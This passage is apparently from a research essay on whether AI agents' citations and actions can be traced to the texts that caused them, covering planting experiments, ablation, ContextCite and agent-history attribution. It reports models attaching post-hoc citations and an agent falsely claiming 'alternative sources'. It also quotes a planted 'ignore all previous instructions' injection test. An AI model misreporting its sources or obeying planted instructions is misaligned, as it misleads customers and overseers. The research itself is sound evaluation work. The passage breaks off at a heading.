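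A separate search run after the answer cannot show what caused it, because the search uses only the finished text. It would find the same returns article whether the 30-day limit came from the system prompt or from training, and that article might never have been in the model's context. The search may happen to find the article that did influence the answer, but the company has no way of knowing when it has. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way "unfaithful by design", which is slightly too strong, because a citation to an article that did influence the answer would be faithful by their own definition.

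*C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace an answer's sources afterwards using the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which are numbers the model computes while processing text. The objection to a second search doesn't apply to these methods in the same way, but a shop that rents its model usually can't read those numbers.

When the model writes the citation markers itself, its context contains both the article and the answer, so a citation could reflect what the model used, but it doesn't have to. The model predicts a marker like any other token, from the text so far, which by then includes the answer. It can therefore choose a passage that resembles the answer, just as the separate search does.

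### The first planting experiment

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published the first test of whether models post-rationalize citations, meaning that they attach a passage to an answer they already have. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. A model that post-rationalizes, however, may choose passages by little more than matching words. If so, adding matching words to an irrelevant passage should attract its citations.

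The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The 1,444 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, software searched Wikipedia and gave the model the five best passages, each about 100 tokens long. The model first wrote an answer without citations and then one with them. The researchers then took a cited statement from the answer, typically about four tokens such as a name, appended it to a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again.

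In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" inserted at the end of a sentence about the nation's challenges. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

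*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the counts for the three places where they planted words:

| Passage that received the words | Reruns with the same statement | Reruns that cited the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
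| Passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

These rates exclude reruns in which the original statement did not reappear, since those reruns had no citation to compare. The exclusion matters because the researchers planted words in 702 relevant but uncited passages, and 273 is 39% of 702.

Citing the planted passage would be reasonable if it really did contain the answer after the change. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited a planted passage and gave it only that passage. The model reproduced its statement for 57 of the 273 relevant passages. When given all the passages it had originally cited for the statement, it did so 111 times. The planted passages were therefore usually not enough to produce the answer, but the researchers were surprised that the original sources were not enough either in more than half the cases.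 They suggest that the model's answers are unstable and that some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

A further, weaker reason for doubt is that Command R+ lists the documents it will cite before it answers, but does not always follow the list. In 522 of about 1,430 answers it cited fewer documents than it had listed, and in 12 it cited some that were not on the list. Wallat and colleagues take this mismatch as a reason to question the citations, although a listed document might simply turn out not to be needed.

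### Adding a control

The Wallat experiment counted how often the model cited a planted passage, but not how often it would have cited the same passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and subtracted it:

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. The model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. At each step the software chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

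The researchers planted the four consecutive words with the most characters from a cited sentence. After the rerun, they found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked which passage it cited.

In one of their examples, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

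For the main test, the researchers planted four words in a passage that the search had found but the answer had not cited. The control rate here is zero by design, because deleting the four words restores the original context exactly, and the model then writes its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. A check of 10,720 records found six exceptions, all from answers that repeat a sentence. For random passages, the researchers had to run the control separately, because the model might cite a replacement passage even with no words planted in it. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

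The first column of results below is for Qwen2.5-7B, and the others are for three search agents that developers had trained from it. All the rates come from the main test, so they can be attributed to the planted words.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
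| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put Qwen's rate on Wikipedia at roughly one citation in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the count over all three Wikipedia datasets is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is far lower for every model, and the researchers can't say whether the web text or the longer answers explain this. A rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, such as a shop's help centre.

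The three search agents were a test of whether better answers bring better citations. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and rewards correct ones. There was no sign that learning to answer correctly from documents had also taught the agents to cite the documents they used. Eleven of the twelve differences from Qwen were too small to distinguish from chance. In the twelfth, R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than Qwen on RAGTruth.

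Khan and Bhuyan point out that the rewards never depend on whether the model cites the right passage, so they do not train it to do so. Their samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, but they could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents had also learned to run their own searches, whereas here they received fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents differ from Qwen in the data their developers trained them on. Still, if a vendor's agent now answers more questions correctly, that alone is not a reason to trust its citations more.

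### What the control means for the earlier 55%

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. This is the condition in which Wallat and colleagues had found 55%. The result for Qwen depends heavily on which citations one counts:

| Dataset | Cited anywhere in the answer, with planting | Same, without planting | Cited for the matching sentence, with planting | Same, without planting |
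|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 | 123 of 123 | 16 of 123 | 0 of 123 |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 | 61 of 61 | 12 of 61 | 0 of 61 |
| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 | 623 of 623 | 67 of 623 | 1 of 623 |

If any citation of the passage counts, the citation rate with the planted words is 79% to 90%. The control rate is 100% because the researchers chose passages that the answer had already cited, so the planted words made a citation less likely. If only a citation for the matching sentence counts, the control rate is almost zero and the planted words raise it by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth has enough questions in this condition for a reliable estimate.

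Wallat and colleagues asked whether the model cited the planted passage for the specific statement they had planted. Their measure corresponds to the matching-sentence columns, where the control is close to zero, so the 100% control does not show that the earlier 55% was an illusion.

The earlier experiment, however, lacked such a control. Nobody reran Command R+ without the planted words, so we don't know how often it would have cited those passages anyway. If its replies varied from run to run, some of the 290 citations may have been due to chance. This seems quite possible, since the model often cites several documents at once and had already cited the passage elsewhere in the same answer. The 57% figure is uncertain for the same reason.

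We also can't simply replace the 55% with Khan and Bhuyan's 11 to 20 points. Command R+ could add the planted passage to its existing citations, as it did with the Nixon speech. Qwen could give only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original, which is a harder test. The models also differ greatly in size and training. The earlier rates may overstate the effect of the planted words, but we can't tell from the later experiment by how much.

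### Does a moved citation mean an unfaithful one?

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment measures how easily planted words attract a citation. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations misreport the source, so it doesn't establish the claim in their summary that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful.

In the Joker example, the model first cited the article about Heath Ledger and may well have taken the name from it. The citation's later move to the cartoon summary shows that matching words can decide where the marker goes, but not that the original citation was unfaithful. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. If the model had learned the name in training and cited the Ledger article only because it matched best, it might still cite that article after the planting, and this would count as good behaviour in the test.

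If planting words moves 14 of 100 citations, all of the original citations could have been faithful, or none. The model may have taken all 100 answers from the passages it originally cited, and 14 citations moved because it tends to cite passages with matching words. Or it may have produced all 100 answers from training, and 86 citations stayed because the original passage was still the better match.

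Planting words may also change how the model reaches its answer. If the model used the altered passage in the second run, its citation was accurate for that run. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes planting has no such effect, and that checking would require looking inside the model. Khan and Bhuyan mention that the model could also have been following their instruction to answer only from the passages, since the altered passage did contain the planted words. They have not reviewed the cases by hand to see how often each explanation applies.

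The experiments support a more limited conclusion, but it matters for the headphones. If four copied words are sometimes enough to redirect a citation, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from. Help-centre articles often repeat one another, and the phrase "within 30 days of delivery" might appear in the returns article, the page on damaged parcels and a list of frequent questions. A model that matches words could cite any of the three, even if nobody had planted the phrase.

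### How a small model decides to cite

The planting experiments look only at the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss examined the inside of a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out which parts of the network affect whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. For a question about Uganda's capital, the supporting document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant, and supplied the answer's opening words, "The capital of Uganda is". After "Kampala", the model could start a citation with an opening square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

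The researchers used a technique called activation patching. As the network processes a text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers copied the activations at one place in one run into the same place in the run with the unrelated document, then let the rest of the computation continue. If the model then starts a citation, the copied activations carried something that matters for citing. This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only those activations.

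To measure the effect, let D be the score of the opening bracket minus the score of the full stop. The size of the effect is then

(D after patching − D with unrelated document) / (D with supporting document − D with unrelated document).

If D is 4 with the supporting document, −2 with the unrelated one and 1 after patching, the result is 3/6, or 0.5. The patch has restored half of the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

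van Dort and Heuss found that the decision relies heavily on matching names. An early part of the network processes "Uganda" in the document, and information about it then reaches the second "Uganda", in the question. The question is word for word the same in both runs. Even so, replacing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore the citation or to break it. It seems that the network marks the name there as one that the document also contains.

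Many other components contribute later, mostly in the middle layers. Disrupting one particular component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. The researchers infer that several conditions must all hold before the model cites, so one unmet condition can prevent a citation.

The researchers expected the activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", to be central, because a faithful citation should depend on the model having used the document to find the answer. But they were not among the most decisive activations, which suggests that the model can answer by one process and decide whether to cite by another that runs partly alongside it.

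A further experiment supports the idea. When the researchers strengthened the components involved in citing by a factor of 1.2, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening components to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. So citing can largely be switched on and off without changing the answer. But van Dort and Heuss did not map the part of the network that produces the answer, so citing and answering may still share important steps.

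The study's design also made a finding about names more likely, because the unrelated sentence had the same form as the supporting one and the two runs differed mainly in the names they contained. The more informative result is that the country named in the question had more influence than the answer did. A document such as "Uganda lies in East Africa", which contains the right name but not the answer, would have been a stronger test of whether the name alone is enough.

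Each question asked for a single fact, and the document was a single short sentence. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to 6,808 questions that require several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the model still nearly always failed. The model was a small one from 2024, and a larger one, or one trained specifically to cite, may work differently.

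Matching names might explain why Command R+ cited planted passages much more often when they were relevant in the earlier experiment. A passage about *Rocky* shares a name with a question about *Rocky*, while the Nixon speech does not. This is a conjecture, since no one has run activation patching on Command R+.

### From test questions to a service agent

None of these studies tested a deployed service agent. The models answered factual questions from a handful of passages, with no customer history, order lookup or business rules. Many of the answers, such as the capital of Uganda, were probably in the models' training text. A model that gives a small shop's 37-day return limit, which would not be in that text, has almost certainly read it in its context. It is then unlikely to have answered from memory and added the citation afterward, although the citation may still name a different copy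 of the rule from the one the model used.

The experiments also don't cover the system prompt, which also contains the 30-day limit but is not normally among the documents an agent can cite. If the limit came from there, the agent can cite only the returns article or nothing, and a customer will see the article cited. Wallat and colleagues propose letting a model cite "model memory" when it answers from training. A shop could likewise let the agent cite its instructions, though this new label would need testing like any other citation.

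A shop can run the planting experiment on its own agent at modest cost, since Khan and Bhuyan ran theirs on free computing services. Staff could take 200 stored conversations, copy a few words from each answer into an unrelated article in the context, and rerun the conversations. They should also rerun them with the contexts unchanged, because the agent samples its replies and some citations will change without any planting. If the unrelated article is cited in 30 of the planted runs and 8 of the unchanged ones, the planted words account for 11 percentage points. The shop would learn how easily wording misdirects its agent's citations, but not whether the article cited under the headphones refusal influenced that answer.

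## Can removing text show what changed the answer?

The shop can use ablation to learn whether the returns article influenced the refusal. The simplest form, leave-one-out, deletes one text at a time from the stored context and keeps the rest. A text's score is how much less likely the original answer becomes without it.

The shop can measure the drop by letting the agent write new replies and counting the refusals. If it has access to the model's probabilities, there is a faster way. Staff give the model the altered context with the original reply already attached, and the network computes how probable each token of that reply was. This takes a single pass through the network, whereas writing a reply takes one step per token. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, which is tiny even for a likely reply (40 tokens at 0.9 each give 0.015). Researchers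 therefore compare logarithms, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) do in *AttriBoT*:

score of a text = log P(reply | full context) − log P(reply | context without that text)

This score depends on the exact wording of the reply, so it can drop even when the decision hasn't changed. Without the article, the agent might still refuse but no longer write "within 30 days of delivery". The shop can score just one phrase, but the words before it stay fixed. If the reply begins with "Unfortunately" and staff score only the words after it, removing the rule may barely lower the score, because "Unfortunately" has already made a refusal nearly certain.

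### When two texts say the same thing

Suppose the shop measures the probability of a refusal, whatever the wording. With the article and the 30-day rule in the system prompt both present, it is 0.90. Without the article it is 0.88, without the rule 0.87, and without either 0.15. (These numbers are invented, and this model relies much less on its general knowledge of shops than the one in the earlier table.)

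Leave-one-out gives the article a score of 0.02 and the rule 0.03, although removing both texts lowers the probability by 0.75. As in that table, removing one copy of the limit has little effect while the other remains.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to divide the 0.75 between the two texts. A text's Shapley value is its average effect when the texts are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If the article is added first, the probability of a refusal rises from 0.15 to 0.87, a gain of 0.72. If it is added after the rule, the probability rises only from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The article's value is the average of these gains, 0.37. The rule's gains are 0.73 and 0.03, which average 0.38, so the two values add up to 0.75.

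The remaining 0.15 is the probability of a refusal when neither text is there. It comes from everything staff did not remove: the customer's message, the other instructions and the model's parametric knowledge. It therefore does not measure the effect of training alone. The shop would have to remove more of the context to separate these influences.

A Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. Removing the article lowers the probability by 0.02 if the rule is still there and by 0.72 if it isn't, but never by 0.37. I would rather tell the customer that the limit appeared in two places and that either was enough. Exact Shapley values also require measuring every possible combination of texts, which means 4 measurements for two texts and more than a million for 20.

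This redundancy occurs in real tests too. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages, and had the open model Qwen-3 8B answer them with one or both removed. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. Removing one passage lowered the average score by 0.205, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493. In 13.7% of the questions, the answer survived the removal of either passage alone but failed when both were removed. One such question asked for the name of a book series, and either an article on the *Animorphs* series or an article on one of its books was enough to answer it.

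Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary, although "interchangeable" seems more accurate if the model needs only one of them. The pattern was also less common than the averages suggest. Removing both passages did only 0.046 more damage on average than removing whichever one mattered more, so in most questions one passage mattered far more than the other. However, these questions were designed to need two different facts, and a help centre that repeats its return limit on several pages probably has more redundancy.

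### Random removals and a simple model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, remove many texts at once. Their method treats each sentence of the context as a separate source and works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of sentences to remove, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer, or of one statement in it, given what is left.
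3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, and the converted values have no such limits.
4. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted value by adding up one weight for each sentence that stayed. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero.
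6. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

In ContextCite's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would need 98 removals, but ContextCite used 32. So few are enough because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and LASSO looks for a solution with few non-zero weights. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

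The return limit doesn't behave like that. Suppose staff treat the article and the rule as the only two sources, and the random removals cover all four combinations equally often. A linear model without the penalty then gives the article a weight of 1.9 and the rule 2.0. Both texts now clearly count, because a quarter of the runs lack both. But the model's predictions are wrong:

| Context | Refusal probability (invented) | Linear model's prediction |
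|---|---|---|
| Article and rule | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Rule only | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Article only | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The linear model predicts that deleting the article would lower refusals by 20 percentage points, but deleting it actually lowers them by two. A sum of weights can't represent a case where either of two texts is enough on its own. A shop that uses ContextCite should therefore remove the highest-scoring texts, both one at a time and together, and check how the answers change.

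Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They checked how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives they tried, including leave-one-out. They also planted hostile instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. When the model obeyed, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. If a company's agent reads customers' emails, this could help the company trace a strange refund to an instruction planted in one of them.

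The method can also find a text that the model misread. If the article said 45 days for headphones and 30 for everything else, and the model mixed them up, a search for documents supporting the refusal would find nothing. Removing the article would still change the answer. If the model took a statement from its training, all the scores should be close to zero.

### Do the scores find the right passages?

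Most of these tests use removal to judge a method based on removal. They show that the scores predict the effect of removing text, but not whether that effect is the right thing to measure.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether leave-one-out scores passages that contain an answer to the question above those that don't. Each set of passages had exactly two with answers. The measure is the chance that a passage with an answer scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the other passages were on the same topic, leave-one-out reached 0.876 with three passages in the context and 0.824 with 24. Two standard measures of how well a passage matches the question, one based on shared words and one on similar meaning, scored 0.444 and 0.484 with three passages.

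The same two measures had looked almost perfect with 24 passages when the other passages were about unrelated topics. A vendor could therefore report excellent results for a similarity-based method by testing it on easy material like this. In a shop's help centre, the articles that might explain a refusal are all about returns, so the harder test is the relevant one.

When several passages contained the same answers, the researchers measured how many of the answers the top-ranked passages covered together. Leave-one-out covered 79%, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking, while ContextCite beat the random ranking by 10.5 points. Leave-one-out's better result is surprising given the headphones example. One possible reason is that a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.02 and 0.03 badly understate the effect of the return limit, but they still place both texts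 above an article on headphone care that scores zero.

The paper describes its results in very strong terms, which I don't think they quite deserve. The researchers knew which passages contained an answer, but not which ones the model had used, and a model may already know the answer without reading them. A random ranking also covered about 65% of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

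They also found that passages were less likely to count as used as the context grew. At their estimated rate, doubling the number of passages lowers that chance by roughly 38%. A company that reports every article above a fixed score will therefore list a smaller share of the material when the context is long.

### Making it cheaper

Leave-one-out takes much more computation with long contexts because there are more texts to remove and each pass has more text to process. Doubling the context roughly quadruples the work. Even a hundred passes are feasible for one disputed refusal, but the amount of work matters if the company wants to explain every answer.

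AttriBoT, a system built by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, reduces the computation needed in several ways. When two contexts share their first nine passages, for example, it stores and reuses the computation for those passages, which made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice. It can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only within the paragraphs that matter. The largest reduction comes from using a smaller model from the same family to calculate how probable the large model's answer is after each removal. On one set of questions, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

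Combining these methods made the calculation more than 300 times as fast but less accurate. When the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter stand-in only to select ten sentences for the large model to check, the selection missed 15% of the sentences that stood out for the large model.

The selection is also risky when texts repeat each other. The article and the system prompt would each get a low score in the first round, and the software might discard both before anyone tested removing them together. Staff who know that the limit appears in both should group them from the start.

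*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that needs almost no new removals. While a language model writes, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much of that token's information they pass on. Averaged over all heads, these weights are an unreliable record of what the model used. When the ContextCite researchers tested this average, it was nearly as good as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini.

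The newer method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each head. Its developers made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 examples and fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicted the effects of the removals. Training took about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as running ContextCite on 2,000 answers. After that, scoring an answer took less than half the time of a single pass. The results were comparable to those from fitting a separate linear model for every answer with many removals, and they hardly changed when the developers trained AT2 on general material instead of the task at hand.

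In one example, Phi-3.5-mini stated the length of an American football player's shortest field goal. AT2 gave high scores to the relevant words, while the plain average of the attention weights ranked a seemingly arbitrary word highest.

A company that must examine thousands of answers a day could use AT2 to find the suspicious ones. Its scores only predict the effect of removing text, so staff should still perform the removal when an answer is disputed. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents its model rarely has.

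### When the supplier returns only text

Many suppliers of commercial models don't return the probabilities that leave-one-out and ContextCite need. The simplest solution is to remove a text, run the agent several times and count how often it gives each answer. Jain and Vedam compared answers this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 100 questions, removing one important passage lowered the share of correct answers from 69% to 48%.

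Counting works well for large effects, but small ones take many more runs to detect. If the shop runs the headphones case 20 times with both texts and 20 times with neither, it can expect about 18 refusals in the first set and 3 in the second, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. To distinguish a refusal rate of 0.90 from one of 0.88 at the usual 95% level, the shop would need roughly 1,900 runs of each version. Most complaints don't require that precision, since an effect of two percentage points wouldn't change what the shop tells the customer.

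Researchers have also tried to replace the reruns with a surrogate, a separate model that imitates some aspect of the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collected 20,000 responses from a model and trained a small network to tell genuine pairs of prompt and response from mismatched ones. They used this network to train a second one, which picks out the sentences in a prompt that best account for a given sentence in the response. After training, the method needs no more requests to the original model. LIME, an older removal method, needed about 1,000 requests for every prompt, so the surrogate method uses fewer requests overall after about 20 prompts.

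To test it, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts. For a given sentence in a biography, the surrogate chose the facts that seemed responsible. Llama then wrote one new text from only those facts and another from all the rest, and a separate program rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each text implied the original sentence. The difference between the two ratings should be large if the surrogate chose well:

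| Method | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 |
| Leave-one-out, using probabilities | 0.123 |
| Surrogate | 0.108 |
| Matching similar words | 0.060 |
| Random choice | −0.244 |

On the first measure, the surrogate comes close to the methods that remove text for each answer, and none of the differences is large. On a second measure, based on the probability of the original wording, it did far worse than simple word matching, scoring 0.124 against 0.725. The researchers consider the first measure fairer because a biography can express the same fact in other words. Word matching does well when a text copies its facts almost unchanged.

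Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to occur together in prompts and responses. For the headphones refusal, it would probably select a sentence about the 30-day limit, even if the refusal didn't depend on that sentence, because such sentences tend to appear with such refusals. I would use the surrogate to decide which texts to remove first, not as evidence of what caused the answer.

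### A prompt with holes in it

A more basic objection is that, even when the supplier returns every probability, the answer may change because the deletion damaged the text rather than because it removed information. Suppose staff delete the sentence with the 30-day limit from the article and leave the next one, "This period starts on the day of delivery." "This period" now refers to nothing. ContextCite goes further and deletes about half of all sentences at random. Models learn mostly from connected text, so they may behave differently on such fragments than on a normal prompt.

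Removing a whole article disrupts the context much less than removing a single sentence. The search step often returns different sets of articles for similar questions, so the agent might see a context without the returns article in normal use. The objection is therefore much stronger against scores for single sentences than against scores for whole documents.

Staff can also replace a text instead of deleting it. In their test with known answer passages, Liu and colleagues replaced the removed passage with neutral text of the same length. The gain over a random ranking was 13.4 points, compared with 14.4 for deletion, so the gap that deletion leaves in the prompt didn't seem to drive the result. When Jain and Vedam swapped an important passage for one on a related topic, Qwen-3 8B answered 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.5% after deletion and 58.5% with the original passage.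 These results are reassuring, but they concern whole passages, not isolated sentences.

For the headphones, the best replacement is a small edit like the one in the earlier table, changing "30 days" to "60 days" in both places. The prompt stays normal, and the result shows whether a longer limit would have got the customer a refund, which is what she wants to know. Staff have to find every copy of the limit.

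Another approach is to train the model on text with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Diffusion language models learn by filling in tokens hidden during training. The model has therefore learned to handle positions that contain no information, so hiding part of a prompt doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input. According to the company, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train.

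That is promising for anyone choosing a model, but it can't help a shop whose agent runs on an ordinary one. It also solves only part of the problem, because a model trained to handle gaps can still refuse for a different reason once the 30-day rule is hidden, for example if it relies on its general knowledge of shops.

### From reruns to one refusal

In these reruns, the agent's probability of refusing was 0.90 with both texts and 0.15 with neither. Like any replay, the reruns show what the agent tends to do, but they do not show what produced the one reply the customer received.

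The probabilities still limit what could have happened. If 100 conversations like hers, each with its own random draws, took place once with the two texts and once without them, 90 would end in a refusal with the texts and 15 without them. At most 15 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, so at least 75 depended on the texts. Because 85 conversations would end without a refusal when the texts are missing, at most 85 of the 90 refusals depended on them. The chance that the return limit made the difference in her case is therefore between 83% and 94%, if the shop measured the two probabilities accurately and under the original conditions.

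The same calculation gives a very different result when only the cited article is removed. The agent refuses in 90 of 100 cases with the article and in 88 without it, so between 2 and 12 of the 90 refusals depended on the article. The chance that the customer would have avoided the refusal without it is therefore between 2% and 13%.

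## Can an action be traced to the policy behind it?

The headphones refusal was a single reply to a single context. Service agents also act over many steps, and a rule can then affect the outcome through text the agent wrote along the way. Suppose the customer adds that the left earpiece crackles. The agent reads the rule on faulty goods, looks up the order, tells her that she qualifies for a refund, asks her to confirm and then pays. Its context now contains its own message that she qualifies. If staff delete the rule from this final context and recompute the probability of the refund, it may hardly fall, because the message is still there, even though the rule mattered a great deal when the agent wrote that message.

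Staff could instead delete the rule and rerun the whole conversation, but the agent would then write different messages, and the customer's recorded replies might no longer fit them.

An agent can also lose track of a rule or a fact before it acts. *LedgerAgent* points out that a standard agent keeps no separate record of what it has established, so it has to work it out again from the full prompt before each decision. It may find the right delivery date early on and later act on an outdated one. In *LedgerAgent*, the policy layer that blocked the tablet customer's refund relies on a ledger of such facts. When the layer lets a refund through, that shows only that the rules allowed it, not why the agent chose it.

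### Revealing the history step by step

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about a late parcel and an agent that issues a refund instead of telling her where it is. No program reports an error and the customer is probably pleased, so a search for failures would find nothing. According to the researchers, a note in the agent's memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings outweighed the customer's question.

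Their method for finding such a note divides the recorded history into pieces, each of them a message, a tool result, a memory or a passage of the agent's reasoning. The model receives the first piece, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the network computes how probable the recorded action is. The score of piece i is its gain:

gain = log P(action | pieces 1 to i) − log P(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

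For the late parcel, the results might look like this:

| Piece revealed | Log-probability of the refund (invented) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −14.0 | none |
| Customer asks where order 5521 is | −9.0 | 5.0 |
| Lookup shows that the parcel is delayed | −7.5 | 1.5 |
| Memory note about well-rated refunds | −1.6 | 5.9 |
| Agent's reasoning: a refund will satisfy her | −0.3 | 1.3 |

The memory note raises the probability of a refund from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 5. The customer's question has nearly as large a gain, but that is because the refund command contains her order number, which the model was very unlikely to produce before she mentioned it.

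In the second stage, the researchers look for the decisive sentences within the pieces that had large gains. They compute two quantities for each sentence, using the history only up to the piece that contains it:

drop = log P(action | history) − log P(action | history without the sentence)

hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | history)

They rank the sentences by the sum of the two. The probability given the full history cancels out, which leaves

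drop + hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | history without the sentence).

A sentence therefore scores high if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the history doesn't. But a lone sentence, without even the customer's message, is a very strange prompt, so the objection that deletions damage the text applies more strongly here than to leave-one-out.

The step-by-step gains are not well suited to tracing an action to a policy. They begin with the second piece, so a system prompt that comes first, where companies put their rules, gets no score. The method also favours whatever arrives last when an action depends on several texts together. In the headphones case, the 30-day rule is there from the start, but a refusal becomes likely only when the lookup returns a delivery date 35 days ago, so the method would pick out the lookup. That is a reasonable answer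 to the question of what triggered the refusal, but not to the question of which rule the agent applied.

### Eight histories

The late parcel is only an example in the paper's introduction. Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight other histories. They designed seven and took the eighth from GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, acted as the agent in all eight and computed the probabilities.

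The closest case to the refund involves a family finance assistant told to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop and reported that the laptop had helped him earn $800. When he later asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommended it. The method gave the highest score to his report about the laptop and, within that report, to the sentences about money.

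In another history, the agent had to write a training manual from a report it could not find. It claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The method gave the highest score to the user's request, which described the report's findings in detail. This result is useful because it contradicts the agent's claim about its sources.

To check the sentence rankings, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action. Only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages would fit 15 and 13 out of 16 passages, so the lead may be a difference of two passages. Also, the annotators marked what looked influential to them, and Jacovi and Goldberg would call agreement with such judgements plausibility. *AgentDoG*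 (2026), a system that checks agents' behaviour for safety risks, has adopted the method, but it too supports the method with qualitative case studies.

### A larger test

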